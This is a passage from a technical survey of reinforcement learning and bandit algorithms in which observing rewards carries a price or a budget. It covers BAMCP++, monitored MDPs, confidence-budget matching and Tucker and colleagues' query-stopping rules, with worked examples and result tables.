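The agent then takes the option with the highest average. BAMCP, an existing search algorithm of this kind, converges to the best policy given unlimited simulations, but queries far too little with a realistic number. The fast policy in step 3 learns only from real queries, the agent makes real queries only if simulated ones prove worthwhile, and simulated ones are worthwhile only if the fast policy uses the answers. Schulze and Evans's version, BAMCP++, lets the fast policy learn from simulated answers as well. It also averages several runs before extending a branch, so that a few unlucky runs don't rule out querying.

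A simulation can undervalue a query if the simulated agent doesn't use what it learns. In Schulze and Evans's bandit test, there are two actions with rewards of 0 or 1, each query subtracts c = 0.5 from the agent's return, and the agent initially believes each action has a mean reward of 0.5. Querying the first action once moves its estimated mean to 0.75 or 0.25 with equal probability. If the agent then stays after a success and switches after a failure, it expects 0.625 per round instead of 0.5. This gain of 0.125 per round offsets c after four more rounds, so over 12 rounds the query has a net value of 0.875. If the simulated agent instead plays at random after the query, the estimated net value is −0.5.

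The true success rates in the test were 0.2 and 0.8. Schulze and Evans averaged 100 runs at each horizon up to 40, with 200,000 simulations per step. Beyond 15 rounds, BAMCP++ scored close to an agent that always plays the better action and pays for three queries, which would score 30.5 at 40 rounds. BAMCP was nearer to random play, which would score 20 at 40 rounds. At a horizon of 15, BAMCP++ still wrongly rated not querying above querying after 100,000 simulations. BAMCP also failed in an ordinary task with no charge for observing rewards, where exploring is worthwhile only if the agent exploits the discovery many times, so its weakness isn't limited to tasks with query fees.

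Schulze and Evans then used two MDPs, each with a single choice point. In Late Fork, the choice comes at the end, as in the long-Y environment, so only the rewards there are worth querying. In Early Fork, the choice comes at the start, so every later reward is relevant to that choice and the agent should query everywhere. BAMCP++ learned the Late Fork pattern in a three-state version, where its probability of querying was zero at the unavoidable steps and positive at the fork.

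For larger tests, they added 25 random MDPs with five states and three actions. The competitors were simple learners that either queried each pair on its first N visits or followed an MDP version of the mind-changing heuristic. Mean returns after fees, at a price of 0.5 per query, were:

| Task | BAMCP++ | Mind-changing heuristic | First N visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random MDPs | 60.2 | 48.5 | 55.7 |
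| Late Fork (size 5), 30 episodes | 27.4 | 25.7 | 25.6 |
| Late Fork (size 5), 50 episodes | 43.5 | 42.1 | 45.2 |
| Early Fork (size 5), 30 episodes | 23.8 | 22.8 | 23.7 |
| Early Fork (size 5), 50 episodes | 32.9 | 39.3 | 42.9 |

On the random MDPs, BAMCP++ earned more without querying more, which suggests that it chose its queries better. The mind-changing heuristic queried far too much unless Schulze and Evans tuned it separately for each row, which they didn't do for the other two methods. This version of the heuristic uses a fixed, hand-set number in place of m̂, so the result is weak evidence about the bandit rule, which estimates that number from the data.

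BAMCP++ lost its lead as the tasks grew longer. The last row is a toy problem with ten states and 250 steps. At 200,000 simulations per step, the agent runs 50 million simulations to plan one pass through it, and even that was too few to find good exploration strategies in so large a tree. Querying the first N times needs no planning, and it scored 30 per cent more. Schulze and Evans attribute part of this simpler method's success to their choice of tasks. All the rewards were 0 or 1 and the differences between actions were rarely tiny, so one value of N suited nearly every case. If some rewards were much noisier than others, a good agent would have to query those far more often.

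### When seeing the reward depends on the environment

In active reinforcement learning, every request for a reward succeeds and carries the same penalty. But a household robot may have nobody home to ask, or a sensor that covers only part of the kitchen. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) describes such cases by adding a second process, the monitor, which has its own states, actions and rewards and determines whether the agent sees the reward from its task. The agent tries to maximize the discounted sum of both rewards, including the task rewards it doesn't see. Active reinforcement learning is the special case where the agent chooses whether to ask, every request succeeds, and the monitor's reward for asking is −c.

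In their 3×3 grids, reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, some versions have bad cells with a reward of −10, and each monitored step subtracts 0.2. The best policy goes to the goal, avoids the bad cells and never asks to see the reward. Two simple ways of handling hidden rewards fail to find this policy. An agent that counts a hidden reward as zero crosses the bad cells unmonitored and asks only when it is about to reach the goal. An agent that ignores steps with hidden rewards doesn't learn that acting unmonitored is worthwhile, so it keeps asking forever. An agent that replaces each hidden reward with the average it has seen for that state and action learned the best policy in all three grids.

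Parisi and colleagues plot the return of the agent's current policy with exploration switched off. The penalty of 0.2 lowers this score if the agent still makes queries during evaluation, but queries made during training don't affect it. Two agents that reach the same policy after the same number of steps therefore get the same score at that step, even if one made a hundred times as many queries to get there. Cost-inclusive regret would differ between them because it also counts the training queries.

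The exploration method in *Beyond Optimism* also does not account for the cost of a query. It sends the agent to the state-action pair it has tried least whenever that pair's count falls too far behind the logarithm of the elapsed time. This keeps the agent from getting stuck in a policy of never pressing the button.

*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* divides learning into "observe" episodes, in which the agent seeks out rewards it has never seen, and "optimize" episodes, in which it pursues its objective and assumes the worst about rewards still unseen. In practice, the number of observe episodes grows logarithmically with the total number of episodes. The method outperformed the one from *Beyond Optimism* on 43 of 48 benchmarks and matched it on the other five, but this comparison again used test-time returns without exploration. The paper's theorem limits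 the number of steps at which the agent's policy is more than a chosen amount ε worse than the best achievable one. The policy's value includes monitoring fees, so unnecessary queries can add to this count. However, each such step counts only once, no matter how far the policy falls short, so the theorem does not directly limit fees or queries.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, come closer to fully accounting for the penalty on queries. Their simulated robot earns 1 for watering a dry plant, loses 1 for overwatering, and loses 0.2 each time it asks to see its reward. With eight plants on a 10×10 grid, there are more than 10^21 states, so the agent uses neural networks to predict rewards in states it hasn't visited. They plot the discounted return during training, including query penalties, and separately plot how often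 the agent asks. An agent with a learned reward model soon stopped asking and came close to the best possible return, while one that counted hidden rewards as zero ended up asking all the time.

The reward model can also estimate rewards that the agent cannot query. When only the left half of the room was monitored, the robot learned to water plants about equally well in both halves. It also watered cacti, which grew only in the unmonitored half, where each watering carried a penalty of 1 that the robot never observed.

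## Hard limits on the number of reward queries, from 2021

Active reinforcement learning subtracts a set amount of reward for each query, and some operators have no sensible way to choose that amount. Efroni and colleagues give the example of an online recommendation service, where nobody can say how many good recommendations would make up for annoying a user with a request for feedback. It may be easier to limit how often the service can ask.

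The agent sees the current value of the budget B(t), the total number of queries allowed so far, but not its future values. The budget never falls, so unused queries stay available. It can otherwise follow any pattern, including one that an adversary chooses in advance or in response to what happens during the game. The adversary doesn't control the rewards, which come from a fixed distribution between 0 and 1 for each action.

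### The least regret a budget allows

Suppose there are K actions and the whole budget B is available from the first round. Efroni and colleagues prove that for every agent there is a problem on which its expected regret is at least

(1/140)·min{T√(K/B), T}.

Their proof starts with a problem in which every action pays 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent has to divide T rounds and B queries among K actions, so there is an action that, on average, it plays in at most 5T/(4K) rounds and queries at most 15B/K times. They then raise the mean reward of that action by ε = √(K/B)/35. The agent can rarely detect such a small change with so few queries, so it still plays the improved action in at most three quarters of the rounds on average. It loses ε in each of the other rounds, or at least T√(K/B)/140 in total. If there are more actions than queries, ε is 1/35 and the regret is proportional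 to T.

This is the same growth rate as for label-efficient bandits in which an adversary sets the rewards, so fixed reward distributions make the worst case easier by at most a constant factor.

The lower bound also covers agents that may exceed the budget in some runs but keep to it on average. Some algorithms match the bound's growth rate without ever exceeding the budget, so letting agents exceed it occasionally reduces worst-case regret by at most a constant factor.

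Some actions may be more expensive to evaluate than others. A person can rate a one-line reply in seconds but may need an hour for a long report. If querying action a uses c(a) units of the budget, the lower bound becomes

(1/140)·min{T√(Σc(a)/(B(1 + ln K))), T},

where the sum runs over all the actions. A single expensive action can therefore make the whole problem hard. Take ten actions, of which one costs 91 units per query and the other nine cost 1 each. The sum is 100, the same as if every action cost 10, and the bound is the same too. The agent can afford few queries of the expensive action, so it may be unable to tell whether that action is slightly better or slightly worse than the rest.

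### When the queries arrive

If the budget grows over time, the lower bound applies at every intermediate round t with the budget available by then. Regret never decreases, so an agent that has done badly by round t can't recover the loss later. Efroni and colleagues show that, up to logarithmic factors, this makes regret at least proportional to

Σ min{√(K/B(t)), 1},

with the sum running over all T rounds. Each term is roughly the size of the gap that the agent can't yet detect with the queries it has been allowed so far.

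The table below gives this sum for two actions, 10,000 rounds and about 400 queries, delivered on five schedules. The figures omit the constants and logarithms in the bounds, so they are useful for comparing the schedules but not for predicting a particular agent's regret.

| How the queries arrive | General growth rate | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| All at the start | T√(K/B) | 707 |
| 100 at the start of each 2,500 rounds | √(KTN/B₀), for B₀ queries every N rounds | 984 |
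| B(t) = t^0.65 | √K·T^(1−p/2), for B(t) = t^p | 1,048 |
| B(t) = 0.04t | √(KT/ε), for B(t) = εt | 1,364 |
| All in the last 400 rounds | T | 9,628 |

Spreading the queries evenly over the game only about doubles the sum compared with delivering them all at the start. Delivering them all at the end is far worse, because the agent has to guess for 9,600 rounds. Regret is then proportional to T whenever the budget is small relative to T.

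If the agent can make at most εt queries by round t, regret still grows like √T, as it does when every reward is visible. Allowing queries in only 4 per cent of rounds multiplies the rate by five, as it does for label budgets. If the limit is t^(2/3) queries, regret grows like T^(2/3), which is also the worst-case rate for an agent charged a fixed amount per query. The rates match because the best number of queries under a fixed charge also grows like T^(2/3).

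The lower bound holds even for an agent that knows the entire budget sequence in advance. Algorithms that see only the current budget can match this bound up to logarithmic factors, so knowing future budgets helps little in the worst case. Efroni and colleagues found this surprising because one would expect such knowledge to help an agent plan its queries. They leave open whether knowing future budgets helps on other problems.

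### Asking whenever the budget allows

Efroni and colleagues first analyse an agent that spends each query as soon as it can. They allow for contexts, which are pieces of information the agent sees before acting, such as the language of an incoming message. A policy here is a rule that assigns an action to each context. The method, which they call a greedy reduction, turns any ordinary bandit algorithm into one that respects a budget:

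1. If a query is available, the agent takes the next policy from the ordinary algorithm, acts on it, queries the reward and passes the result to the algorithm.
2. If no query is available, the agent picks at random one of the policies it used in earlier queried rounds. It acts on that policy and learns nothing.

Suppose the ordinary algorithm has regret √(Kn) after n rounds with feedback. With two actions and 400 queries available at the start, it loses about 28 over the first 400 rounds, or 0.07 per round. A policy drawn at random from those rounds also loses 0.07 per round on average, so playing it for the remaining 9,600 rounds adds 679. The total is 707, the same as in the first row of the table. The draw is random because the algorithm's guarantee bounds its total loss, not the loss of its most recent policy.

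In general, if the ordinary algorithm's regret is at most αT^β + C, the greedy agent's regret is at most

αT^β + C + Σ (α/B(t)^(1−β) + C/B(t)).

For bandits with β = 1/2 and α proportional to √K, this matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

Efroni and colleagues also explain why querying early works so well. For a problem without contexts or other feedback, with a fixed horizon and a fixed number of queries, they show how to convert any agent into one that makes all its queries first and has the same expected regret. If an agent plays 50 rounds without querying and then makes a query, it can make that query first and play the 50 rounds afterwards. Its later choices don't change, because it learned nothing during those rounds. This supports the approach Krueger and colleagues used for active bandits, which was to query first and then commit.

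The greedy agent's guarantee requires contexts to arrive at random, independently of each other, so that an old policy does as well on a new context as it did on earlier ones. It also requires the budget to be set in advance, so that its increases don't depend on the contexts.

Efroni and colleagues give an example with two contexts and two actions in which an adversary ties the context to the query budget. In each round, the budget rises by one with probability 1/2, and the adversary presents context 1 if it rises and context 2 if it doesn't. The greedy agent uses each query immediately, so it queries only in context 1 and learns nothing about context 2, which comes up in about half the rounds. Over T rounds, the agent must play one of the two actions in context 2 at most T/4 times on average. If that action always gives a reward of 1 there and the other always gives 0, the agent's expected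 regret is at least T/4. Over 10,000 rounds, the agent makes about 5,000 queries and still has an expected regret of at least 2,500.

The same failure occurs if the contexts are random and the budget rises only in context 1, so it doesn't require a malicious opponent. For example, a moderation service's human raters might work during the day, when most messages are in one language, while messages in another language arrive at night. The filter needs to save some of its daytime ratings for the night-time messages, or it gets no feedback on how well it handles them.

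### Querying only when the answer is uncertain enough

Efroni and colleagues' solution, confidence-budget matching, is to query only when the agent is uncertain about an action relative to the size of its budget. For a bandit in which every query uses one unit of the budget, the agent does the following in each round:

1. For each action, it computes a confidence interval, a range that very probably contains the action's mean reward. After n queries of an action, the interval has width √(6 ln(Kt)/n).
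2. It plays the action whose interval has the highest upper end.
3. It queries the reward if the interval for that action is at least 4√(6K ln(Kt)/B(t)) wide. Otherwise it doesn't ask.

In active reinforcement learning, where querying is part of the choice of action, optimistic agents never query. Here, the agent uses optimism only to choose its action and a separate rule to decide whether to query.

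The logarithms in the two widths cancel, so step 3 amounts to querying an action until it has had about B(t)/(16K) queries. (The paper's pseudocode gives B(t)/(4K) instead, which doesn't follow from its widths.) Constants aside, the rule reserves an equal share of the current budget for each action. The agent therefore can't exceed its budget, and a frequently played action can't use up queries that the agent may later need for another.

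The regret bound follows from the same threshold. Assume the intervals contain the true means. The mean of the best action is then no higher than the upper end of the interval for the action played, so the loss in any round is at most the width of that interval. In a round without a query, the width is below the threshold, which is of order √(K/B(t)) up to logarithms. The losses in rounds with a query add up to at most the usual √(KT) for a bandit with full feedback, again up to logarithms. Total regret is therefore of order

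√(KT) + Σ √(K/B(t)),

up to logarithmic factors. If queries of different actions use different amounts of the budget, the sum of the costs c(a) replaces K in the second term. The bound holds even when an adversary adjusts the budget in response to the agent's behaviour. It also holds when the agent learns the current budget only after acting, because the choice of action doesn't depend on it.

As with many such bounds, the growth rate is more informative than the numerical guarantee. With two actions, 10,000 rounds and 400 queries available from the start, the explicit bound is about 24,000, which is more than the agent could lose. The threshold is also so cautious that the agent in this example stops after querying each action 13 times, leaving 374 of its 400 queries unused. Efroni and colleagues acknowledge that a less wasteful condition would improve the constants for simple bandits, but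 they chose this one because the same method of proof works for harder problems.

Under this rule, each action's share of the queries grows with the budget, so the agent keeps querying an action even after it is clearly better than the others. Merlis and colleagues objected to this use of the budget in the same year. Efroni and colleagues mention a related difficulty in proving bounds that depend on the gaps. If two actions are equally good, an agent can never be sure that neither is slightly better, and it may waste its budget trying to find out.

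Saving queries also makes sense only if unused queries carry over. If an operator pays for 40 hours of a rater's time each week and unused hours expire, the agent loses any hours it tries to save. Efroni and colleagues leave expiring budgets and limits on saved queries to future work.

### Linear bandits and reinforcement learning

In a linear bandit, each action has d numerical features, and its mean reward is a weighted sum of those features, with unknown weights. One query can therefore provide information about many actions. An agent that has queried the ratings of several short, polite replies can predict the rating of another one fairly well, so its confidence interval for that reply is narrow even before the agent first uses it.

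Confidence-budget matching has regret of order

d·(√T + Σ 1/√B(t))

here, up to logarithmic factors. The number of actions doesn't appear. With 1,000 possible replies and five features, the contribution of each round without a query falls from about 32/√B(t) to 5/√B(t). For a fixed budget B, Efroni and colleagues prove a lower bound of dT/(80√B), which matches this growth rate.

The linear version also handles contexts chosen by an adversary, which the greedy agent could not. The two-context example above is a linear bandit with four features, one for each combination of context and action. Once the agent has made enough queries in context 1, it saves its remaining queries and can use them when context 2 appears. Its regret then grows like √T, up to logarithmic factors, instead of T/4.

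In episodic reinforcement learning, with T episodes of H steps each, the agent can query the reward of any individual step. Let S be the number of states and L the number of combinations of state, action and step that have a reward other than zero. The main terms of the regret bound are

√(SKH³T) + Σ √(LH²/B(t)),

with the sum running over episodes and logarithmic factors omitted. The first term is the best achievable growth rate when the agent sees every reward. It is already large because the agent also has to learn how its actions change the state, so it can afford to know the rewards less precisely.

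If any combination may have a reward, L equals SKH. Setting B(t) = t then makes the second term twice the first, so one query per episode is enough for regret to grow at the same rate as for an agent that sees all H rewards. If few combinations have a reward, the agent needs fewer queries. With 100 states, four actions and 50 steps, there are 20,000 combinations. If only 200 of them have a reward, one query every 100 episodes is enough, or one for every 5,000 steps. To benefit, the agent has to know in advance that at most 200 combinations have a reward.

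The query rule depends on how uncertain a reward is but not on whether the answer could affect a decision. In Krueger and colleagues' long-Y environment, an agent using confidence-budget matching would therefore query rewards in the shared corridor, leaving fewer queries for the end states.

### Bandits with knapsacks

Query budgets differ from the budgets in bandits with knapsacks, a problem that Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins studied in 2013. In that problem, each action can use up some of the budget, and the agent always sees the reward and the amount used. The game ends when total use exceeds the budget. Efroni and colleagues point out that an agent that has used up its query budget keeps playing and can still use what it has learned.

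This can change which action is best. Suppose the budget is 400, and one action has a mean reward of 0.7 and costs 2, while another has a mean reward of 0.5 and costs 1. If the costs are for playing, the first action earns 140 over 200 rounds and the second earns 200 over 400 rounds, so the second is better. If the costs are only for seeing the reward and the horizon is 10,000 rounds, the first action earns 7,000 and the second 5,000. The agent should then be willing to query the first action despite its higher cost, because it can play that action for free afterwards.

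### Exploring first, then choosing once

Two papers from 2026 completely separate learning from acting. The agent has a fixed budget for observations and is judged only on the quality of its final choice.

*Budgeted Bayesian Bandits for Future Utilization* (Guha, 2026) considers problems such as choosing among many candidate models when there is money for only a limited number of evaluations. The agent has prior beliefs about K independent actions, tries one per round for B rounds, and then selects one. It is scored only on the expected mean reward of the action it selects, so trying a bad action uses up an observation but adds no regret.

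Guha compares the agent with the best policy that has the same query budget, rather than with one that already knows the best action. Suppose each of a million actions is independently worth 1 with probability one in a million and 0 otherwise, and one try reveals which. An agent that knew every value would score about 0.632 on average. The best agent with 100 tries scores about 0.0001, and one that stops after a single try scores about 0.000002. Measured against full knowledge, their regrets are nearly equal, at 0.6320 and 0.6321, even though the first agent is about 50 times as likely to find a good action. Measured against the best policy with 100 tries, the first agent has no regret and the second misses about 98% of the achievable score.

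Computing the best policy exactly takes exponential time in general, so Guha looks for efficient algorithms that are guaranteed a fixed fraction of its score. An earlier algorithm by Guha and Munagala guarantees one third. The new paper raises this to 0.43 with the following method:

1. It relaxes the problem so that the limits on tries and on final selections have to hold only on average. The agent can then plan for each action separately, deciding when to keep trying it, select it or give up on it.
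2. It ranks the actions by expected reward relative to the share of these limits that their plans use.
3. It carries out the plans in that order under the real budget, moving on whenever it gives up on an action. If the budget runs out partway through a plan, it selects the current action.

A second algorithm's guarantee approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, when observations are independent draws from each action's unknown reward distribution and the achievable reward is not too small relative to the budget. Most of the loss in this guarantee comes from having to select a single action. Replacing the average limit on tries with a hard one adds little to the loss, consistent with Efroni and colleagues' result that being allowed to exceed the budget occasionally helps little. Guha also derives an upper bound on how much the choice could improve with further evaluation, which the agent can use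 to decide when to stop before the budget runs out.

Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, study an agent that has a fixed dataset of recorded steps without rewards and cannot try actions itself. It may ask for B reward labels. It trains a model on these labels to estimate the remaining rewards, deliberately erring on the low side, and then learns a policy from the completed dataset.

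They show that this policy falls short of the best one by at most the sum of two terms. The first depends on what the dataset contains, and more labels can't reduce it. If the recorded steps never include a shortcut, labels won't help the agent learn to use it. The second depends on how uncertain the reward model is along the path the best policy would take.

The second term falls like 1/√B, up to a logarithmic factor, if the agent always chooses the label that most reduces uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues describe each step by a list of features and average the squared uncertainty over a fixed selection of steps. Call this average F, and let r be the number of independent feature directions among those steps. Each label reduces F by at least F²/(2r), so 1/F rises by at least 1/(2r). After B labels, F is therefore at most 2r/B, and the bound on the policy's shortfall contains √F. The 1/√B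 rate also appears in Efroni and colleagues' bounds, where the loss is about √(K/B) in each round without a query.

In practice, the agent doesn't know which path the best policy would take. Zhang and colleagues' method, SURE, estimates this from the policy it has learned so far. It favours labels for steps that are likely to lead to promising states and whose rewards are still uncertain. The 1/√B guarantee doesn't cover SURE, because SURE approximates the label-choosing rule to save computation and its estimates change as labels arrive. But in small simulated problems that satisfied the theory's assumptions, SURE and the exact rule needed the same number of labels. With 48 states, both needed 12 labels to reach 95 per cent of the return achieved with every label, while choosing labels at random took 132.

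Zhang and colleagues also tested the method on larger simulated tasks, averaging 50 trials for each strategy. The table gives the percentage of states that each strategy had to label to reach the same 95 per cent mark in two mazes and a running task:

| Task | SURE | Uncertainty only | Promising states only | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2d-Medium | 0.20 | 1.96 | 1.46 | 2.25 |
| Maze2d-Large | 0.15 | 2.79 | 2.51 | 2.88 |
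| HalfCheetah | 0.71 | 2.49 | 4.10 | 7.06 |

In the larger maze, choosing labels by uncertainty alone was hardly better than choosing them at random. Many of the uncertain rewards were in places that a good policy would never visit. Confidence-budget matching also uses only uncertainty to decide whether to query, but its agent queries only the actions it takes, and its optimism leads it towards actions that might be good. An agent choosing from a fixed dataset lacks this guidance, so its selection rule must also account for which states are promising.

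## How small regret can be when each query has a price, 2022 to 2026

Krueger and colleagues proposed rules for deciding when to stop querying but proved no guarantees for them. In 2023, Tucker and colleagues proved that cost-inclusive regret must reach the order of c^(1/3)·T^(2/3) on some problems, and they gave algorithms that match this rate up to logarithmic factors. Converting a query budget into a price gives the same rate.

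### Finding one slightly biased coin

In their lower-bound proof, each action is a coin that pays 1 for heads and 0 for tails. One of the K coins, picked at random, lands heads with probability (1 + ε)/2, and the others are fair. The agent loses ε/2 on average whenever it plays a fair coin. The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose first that every coin is fair. The agent can't play all of them often, so with probability at least 1/3 it plays the picked coin at most 6T/K times.
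2. Now bias that coin. Seeing n flips changes the probability of any event by at most ε√n, so the agent still neglects the biased coin with probability at least 1/3 − ε√n.
3. An agent that neglects it loses ε/2 in at least T − 6T/K rounds. With fees, cost-inclusive regret is therefore at least ((K − 6)/2K)·εT·(1/3 − ε√n) + cn.
4. Set ε = (c/T)^(1/3). The first term is large if the agent makes few queries and the second is large if it makes many. Even the best n leaves a total of order c^(1/3)·T^(2/3).

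With ten coins, 10,000 rounds and a price of 1, this gives a lower bound of only 26. With six or fewer coins, the factor K − 6 is zero or negative, which makes the bound useless. The proof therefore doesn't cover the two-action problems that researchers usually test on, though a later proof does.

### The gap below which asking is not worth its price

For an agent choosing between a known action and an unknown one, Tucker and colleagues calculate the gap at which the fees for finding out which is better equal the loss from choosing wrongly. With δ as the permitted chance of error, their bounds put it at

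Δ = (8c·log(2T/δ)/T)^(1/3).

For smaller gaps, these bounds favour committing without finding out. Without the constant and the logarithm, the threshold is the hardest gap from the earlier calculation, (c/T)^(1/3), which changes with price and horizon as follows:

| Query price (c) | T = 1,000 | T = 10,000 | T = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.022 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.046 | 0.022 |
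| 100 | 0.464 | 0.215 | 0.100 |

Only the ratio of price to horizon matters, so a hundredfold price increase has the same effect as a game a hundredth as long.

The chatbot with reply styles rated 0.7 and 0.5 has a gap of 0.2, just below the threshold of 0.215 for a price of 100 per rating and 10,000 replies. If it picks a style at random, it loses 1,000 in reward on average. One rating of each style would lower its chance of picking the worse one from 50 to 40 per cent, saving 200, the same as the cost of the two ratings. Two ratings of each style would save 300 but cost 400.

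### Three ways to decide when to stop

Tucker and colleagues' simplest algorithm, Fixed-N, decides the number of queries in advance. It starts from an ordinary bandit algorithm whose plain regret is at most A√n after n observed rounds. It runs this algorithm with a query in each of the first

n = (TA/2c)^(2/3)

rounds, then continues without queries. The proof assumes that the average loss per round doesn't rise after the queries stop. Plain regret is then at most TA/√n, and adding fees of cn gives the sum that the budget calculation minimised.

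Setting A to √2 gives the same 368 queries as before for two actions, 10,000 rounds and a price of 1. Proven values of A are usually much larger because they include conservative constants and logarithmic factors. If A is ten times as large, the agent makes 4.6 times as many queries. Fixed-N also makes the same number of queries whether the actions are nearly equal or far apart.

Worth-it-Width uses the answers to decide when to stop. In each round:

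1. It computes a confidence interval for each action's mean reward. The action with the highest lower end becomes the leader.
2. For every other action, it subtracts the leader's lower end from that action's upper end. The result is the largest plausible loss per round from committing to the leader.
3. If none of these gaps exceeds (8c·log(2KT/δ)/T)^(1/3), it commits to the leader. Otherwise it takes the action with the largest gap, counting the leader's own interval as a gap, and the leader, and queries whichever it has observed less.

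With two actions, 10,000 rounds, a price of 1 and δ = 0.05, the threshold in step 3 is 0.22. The agent makes about 420 queries if the estimated means are 0.5 apart, 1,200 if they are 0.2 apart, and 4,400 if they are equal. The agent adapts to the problem, but its confidence intervals are so wide that it can spend several times the best budget.

The third rule, Delta Max Regret, compares the price with what one more answer would do to a regret bound. Let Φ be an upper bound on the agent's loss per round. The agent queries if

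(T − t)·(Φ now − Φ after one more query) ≥ c.

Suppose Φ is √2/√n after n queries. At n = 100, the next query lowers Φ from 0.1414 to 0.1407. Over the remaining 9,900 rounds, that reduction adds up to about 7, which exceeds the query price of 1, so the agent makes the query. It stops after about 360 queries, nearly the same number as Fixed-N. If Φ is instead computed from the agent's actual confidence intervals, the stopping time also depends on the answers to its queries.

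Delta Max Regret looks only one query ahead, but it mostly avoids stopping too early, because each answer can shrink the bound a little even when the agent's choice stays the same. Tucker and colleagues present it as a heuristic and do not prove a regret rate for it.

They designed it mainly for problems with contexts, where the agent may need ratings for some messages but not others. In their linear version, Φ depends on the combination of features the agent is least certain about. A query is worth making only if the current action's features help reduce that uncertainty.

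An agent that followed the rule literally would never make its first query when there are two or more features. All directions start out equally uncertain, and one query reduces the uncertainty in only one of them, so the largest uncertainty doesn't fall. The agent did make queries in the experiments, so the implementation presumably differs from the pseudocode.

### How the rules performed

Tucker and colleagues first tested two actions with rewards of 0 or 1 and means of 0.5 ± Δ/2. They set the price of each query to 1 and ran 20 trials at each horizon of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. Fixed-N's results hardly varied with the gap Δ. Delta Max Regret did at least as well as Worth-it-Width throughout and much better at small gaps.

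Neither Delta Max Regret nor Krueger and colleagues' mind-changing heuristic did best in every setting. The heuristic committed earlier and picked the wrong action more often, which mattered little when the gap was small or the game short. Delta Max Regret did better when the gap was larger or the game longer.

Two simplified versions of Worth-it-Width show what its parts contribute. One followed an optimistic bandit algorithm and queried until the two actions' confidence intervals separated, and it did about as badly as an agent that always queries. An optimistic agent stops trying the worse action once that action's upper confidence bound falls to the leader's, when the intervals still overlap, so it keeps querying. The other version fixed this problem by querying the less observed action, but it had no threshold for small gaps. It matched Worth-it-Width at large gaps and did substantially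 worse at small ones, where it kept querying to find the better action even though the choice made little difference.

In a linear problem with five actions, five features and 10,000 rounds, Fixed-N and Delta Max Regret both made more queries when rewards were noisier. Delta Max Regret still did not query in every round when the noise had a standard deviation of √10 and mean rewards lay between −1 and 1.

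The last test used records from the Yahoo! front page, where the site had placed articles at random. Tucker and colleagues kept only the records in which the random choice matched the agent's, which let them simulate the agent choosing the articles. They charged 0.01 or 0.1 per observation over 1,000 rounds. Delta Max Regret performed as well as a regression model trained on all the data without query charges, while Fixed-N did poorly because it made too many queries. They didn't report results here for an agent that never queries, so it is hard to tell how much there was to learn.

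The agents in this test also handled an unknown horizon by assuming a short one and doubling it whenever the game ran longer, while keeping the data they had already collected. This did not hurt the performance of any of the algorithms.

In *Contextual Pandora's Box*, Atsidakou, Caramanis and colleagues (2022) use priced observations as a step towards solving a search problem. A search engine is looking for the cheapest shop, and each check of a shop has a cost. If the engine knows how the prices are distributed, Weitzman's 1979 rule is optimal. Suppose a shop charges 10 or 20 with equal probability and checking it costs 1. The engine should check it only if the best price so far is above 12, because at 12 it has an even chance of saving 2, so the expected saving only equals the cost of checking.

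When the distributions are unknown, the engine must learn such thresholds from features of the shops. Atsidakou and colleagues reduce this to a regression problem in which regret includes a fee for every observation the learner buys. If a regression algorithm has regret r(T), the search algorithm built on it has regret at most 2n·√(T·r(T)) for n shops. For example, regression regret of order T^(2/3) would give search regret of order at most T^(5/6).

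### Why all the queries can come first

Schur, Lago and Fiez (2026), in *The Price of Knowledge*, prove that in a bandit with fixed reward distributions, any agent, however it spaces its queries, has a counterpart that makes all its queries first, commits to one action, and has the same expected cost-inclusive regret. The counterpart works as follows:

1. It runs a simulated copy of the original agent. When the copy queries an action, the counterpart plays and queries that action for real and gives the copy the answer.
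2. When the copy plays an action without querying, the counterpart writes the action down and continues the simulation without using up a real round.
3. After T simulated rounds, it draws one action at random from the list and plays it in every remaining real round.

Suppose the original agent plays ten rounds and queries in rounds 1, 4 and 7. In the other seven rounds, it plays action A four times and action B three times. Its copy makes the three queries first, then plays A in all seven remaining rounds with probability 4/7, or B in all seven with probability 3/7. On average, the copy still plays A four times and B three times. The fees are also the same, since the copy receives the same answers with the same probabilities.

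The counterpart's results are more variable. If A is the best action and B has a gap of 0.2, the original always loses 0.6 in its unqueried rounds, while its counterpart loses either nothing or 1.4. The random draw serves only to show that asking early loses nothing, and a practical agent would do better to commit to the action that looks best after it has received all the answers.

Efroni and colleagues' conversion for hard budgets (Proposition 5) assumes a fixed number of queries. In the version for priced queries, the number can depend on the answers.

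Both results depend on being able to move a query to an earlier round without changing what it reveals. This isn't possible in several of the settings covered so far:

- If rewards change over time, a query made in round 10 may give a different answer from one made in round 9,000.
- If rewards depend on contexts, the agent can't ask about a night-time message before one arrives. Committing to one action for every context may also be a mistake.
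- In an MDP, the agent learns about transitions in rounds without a query. The simulated copy can't get past those rounds unless the agent really plays them.
- If a budget grows over time, the later queries aren't available at the start.

The counterpart also has to know the horizon T. An agent that keeps doubling its estimate of T will start querying again after each doubling, because a longer game makes smaller gaps worth detecting.

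### When some actions cost more to check

Schur and colleagues let the cost of a query vary between actions, as Efroni and colleagues did for budgets. They also use a Gaussian process to model similar actions as having similar rewards. In this statistical model, an observation at one point also reduces uncertainty about nearby points.

The standard measure of difficulty in this model is the maximum information gain γ_T(S), the most that T observations of actions in a set S can reduce uncertainty about their rewards. For one action with a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 1, it is ½·ln(1 + T), or 4.6 for 10,000 rounds. For independent actions the total is at most this amount times the number of actions. The cost-adjusted version is

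Γ_T(c) = ∫ γ_T(actions that cost at least v) dv,

where v runs from zero to the highest price. Take ten independent actions, nine with a price of 1 and one with a price of 91. For v up to 1, all ten actions count, and they contribute at most 46. From 1 to 91 only the expensive action counts, and it contributes 414. The total is 460, or 4.6 times the sum of the prices. Treating every action as if it cost 91 would give about 4,190. Since regret grows with the cube root of this measure, the more precise calculation roughly halves the bound.

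Schur and colleagues' main algorithm, C3-GP, begins by querying the most uncertain actions, for at most about T^(4/7) rounds. It then repeats these steps:

1. It takes as leader the action with the highest lower end of its confidence interval.
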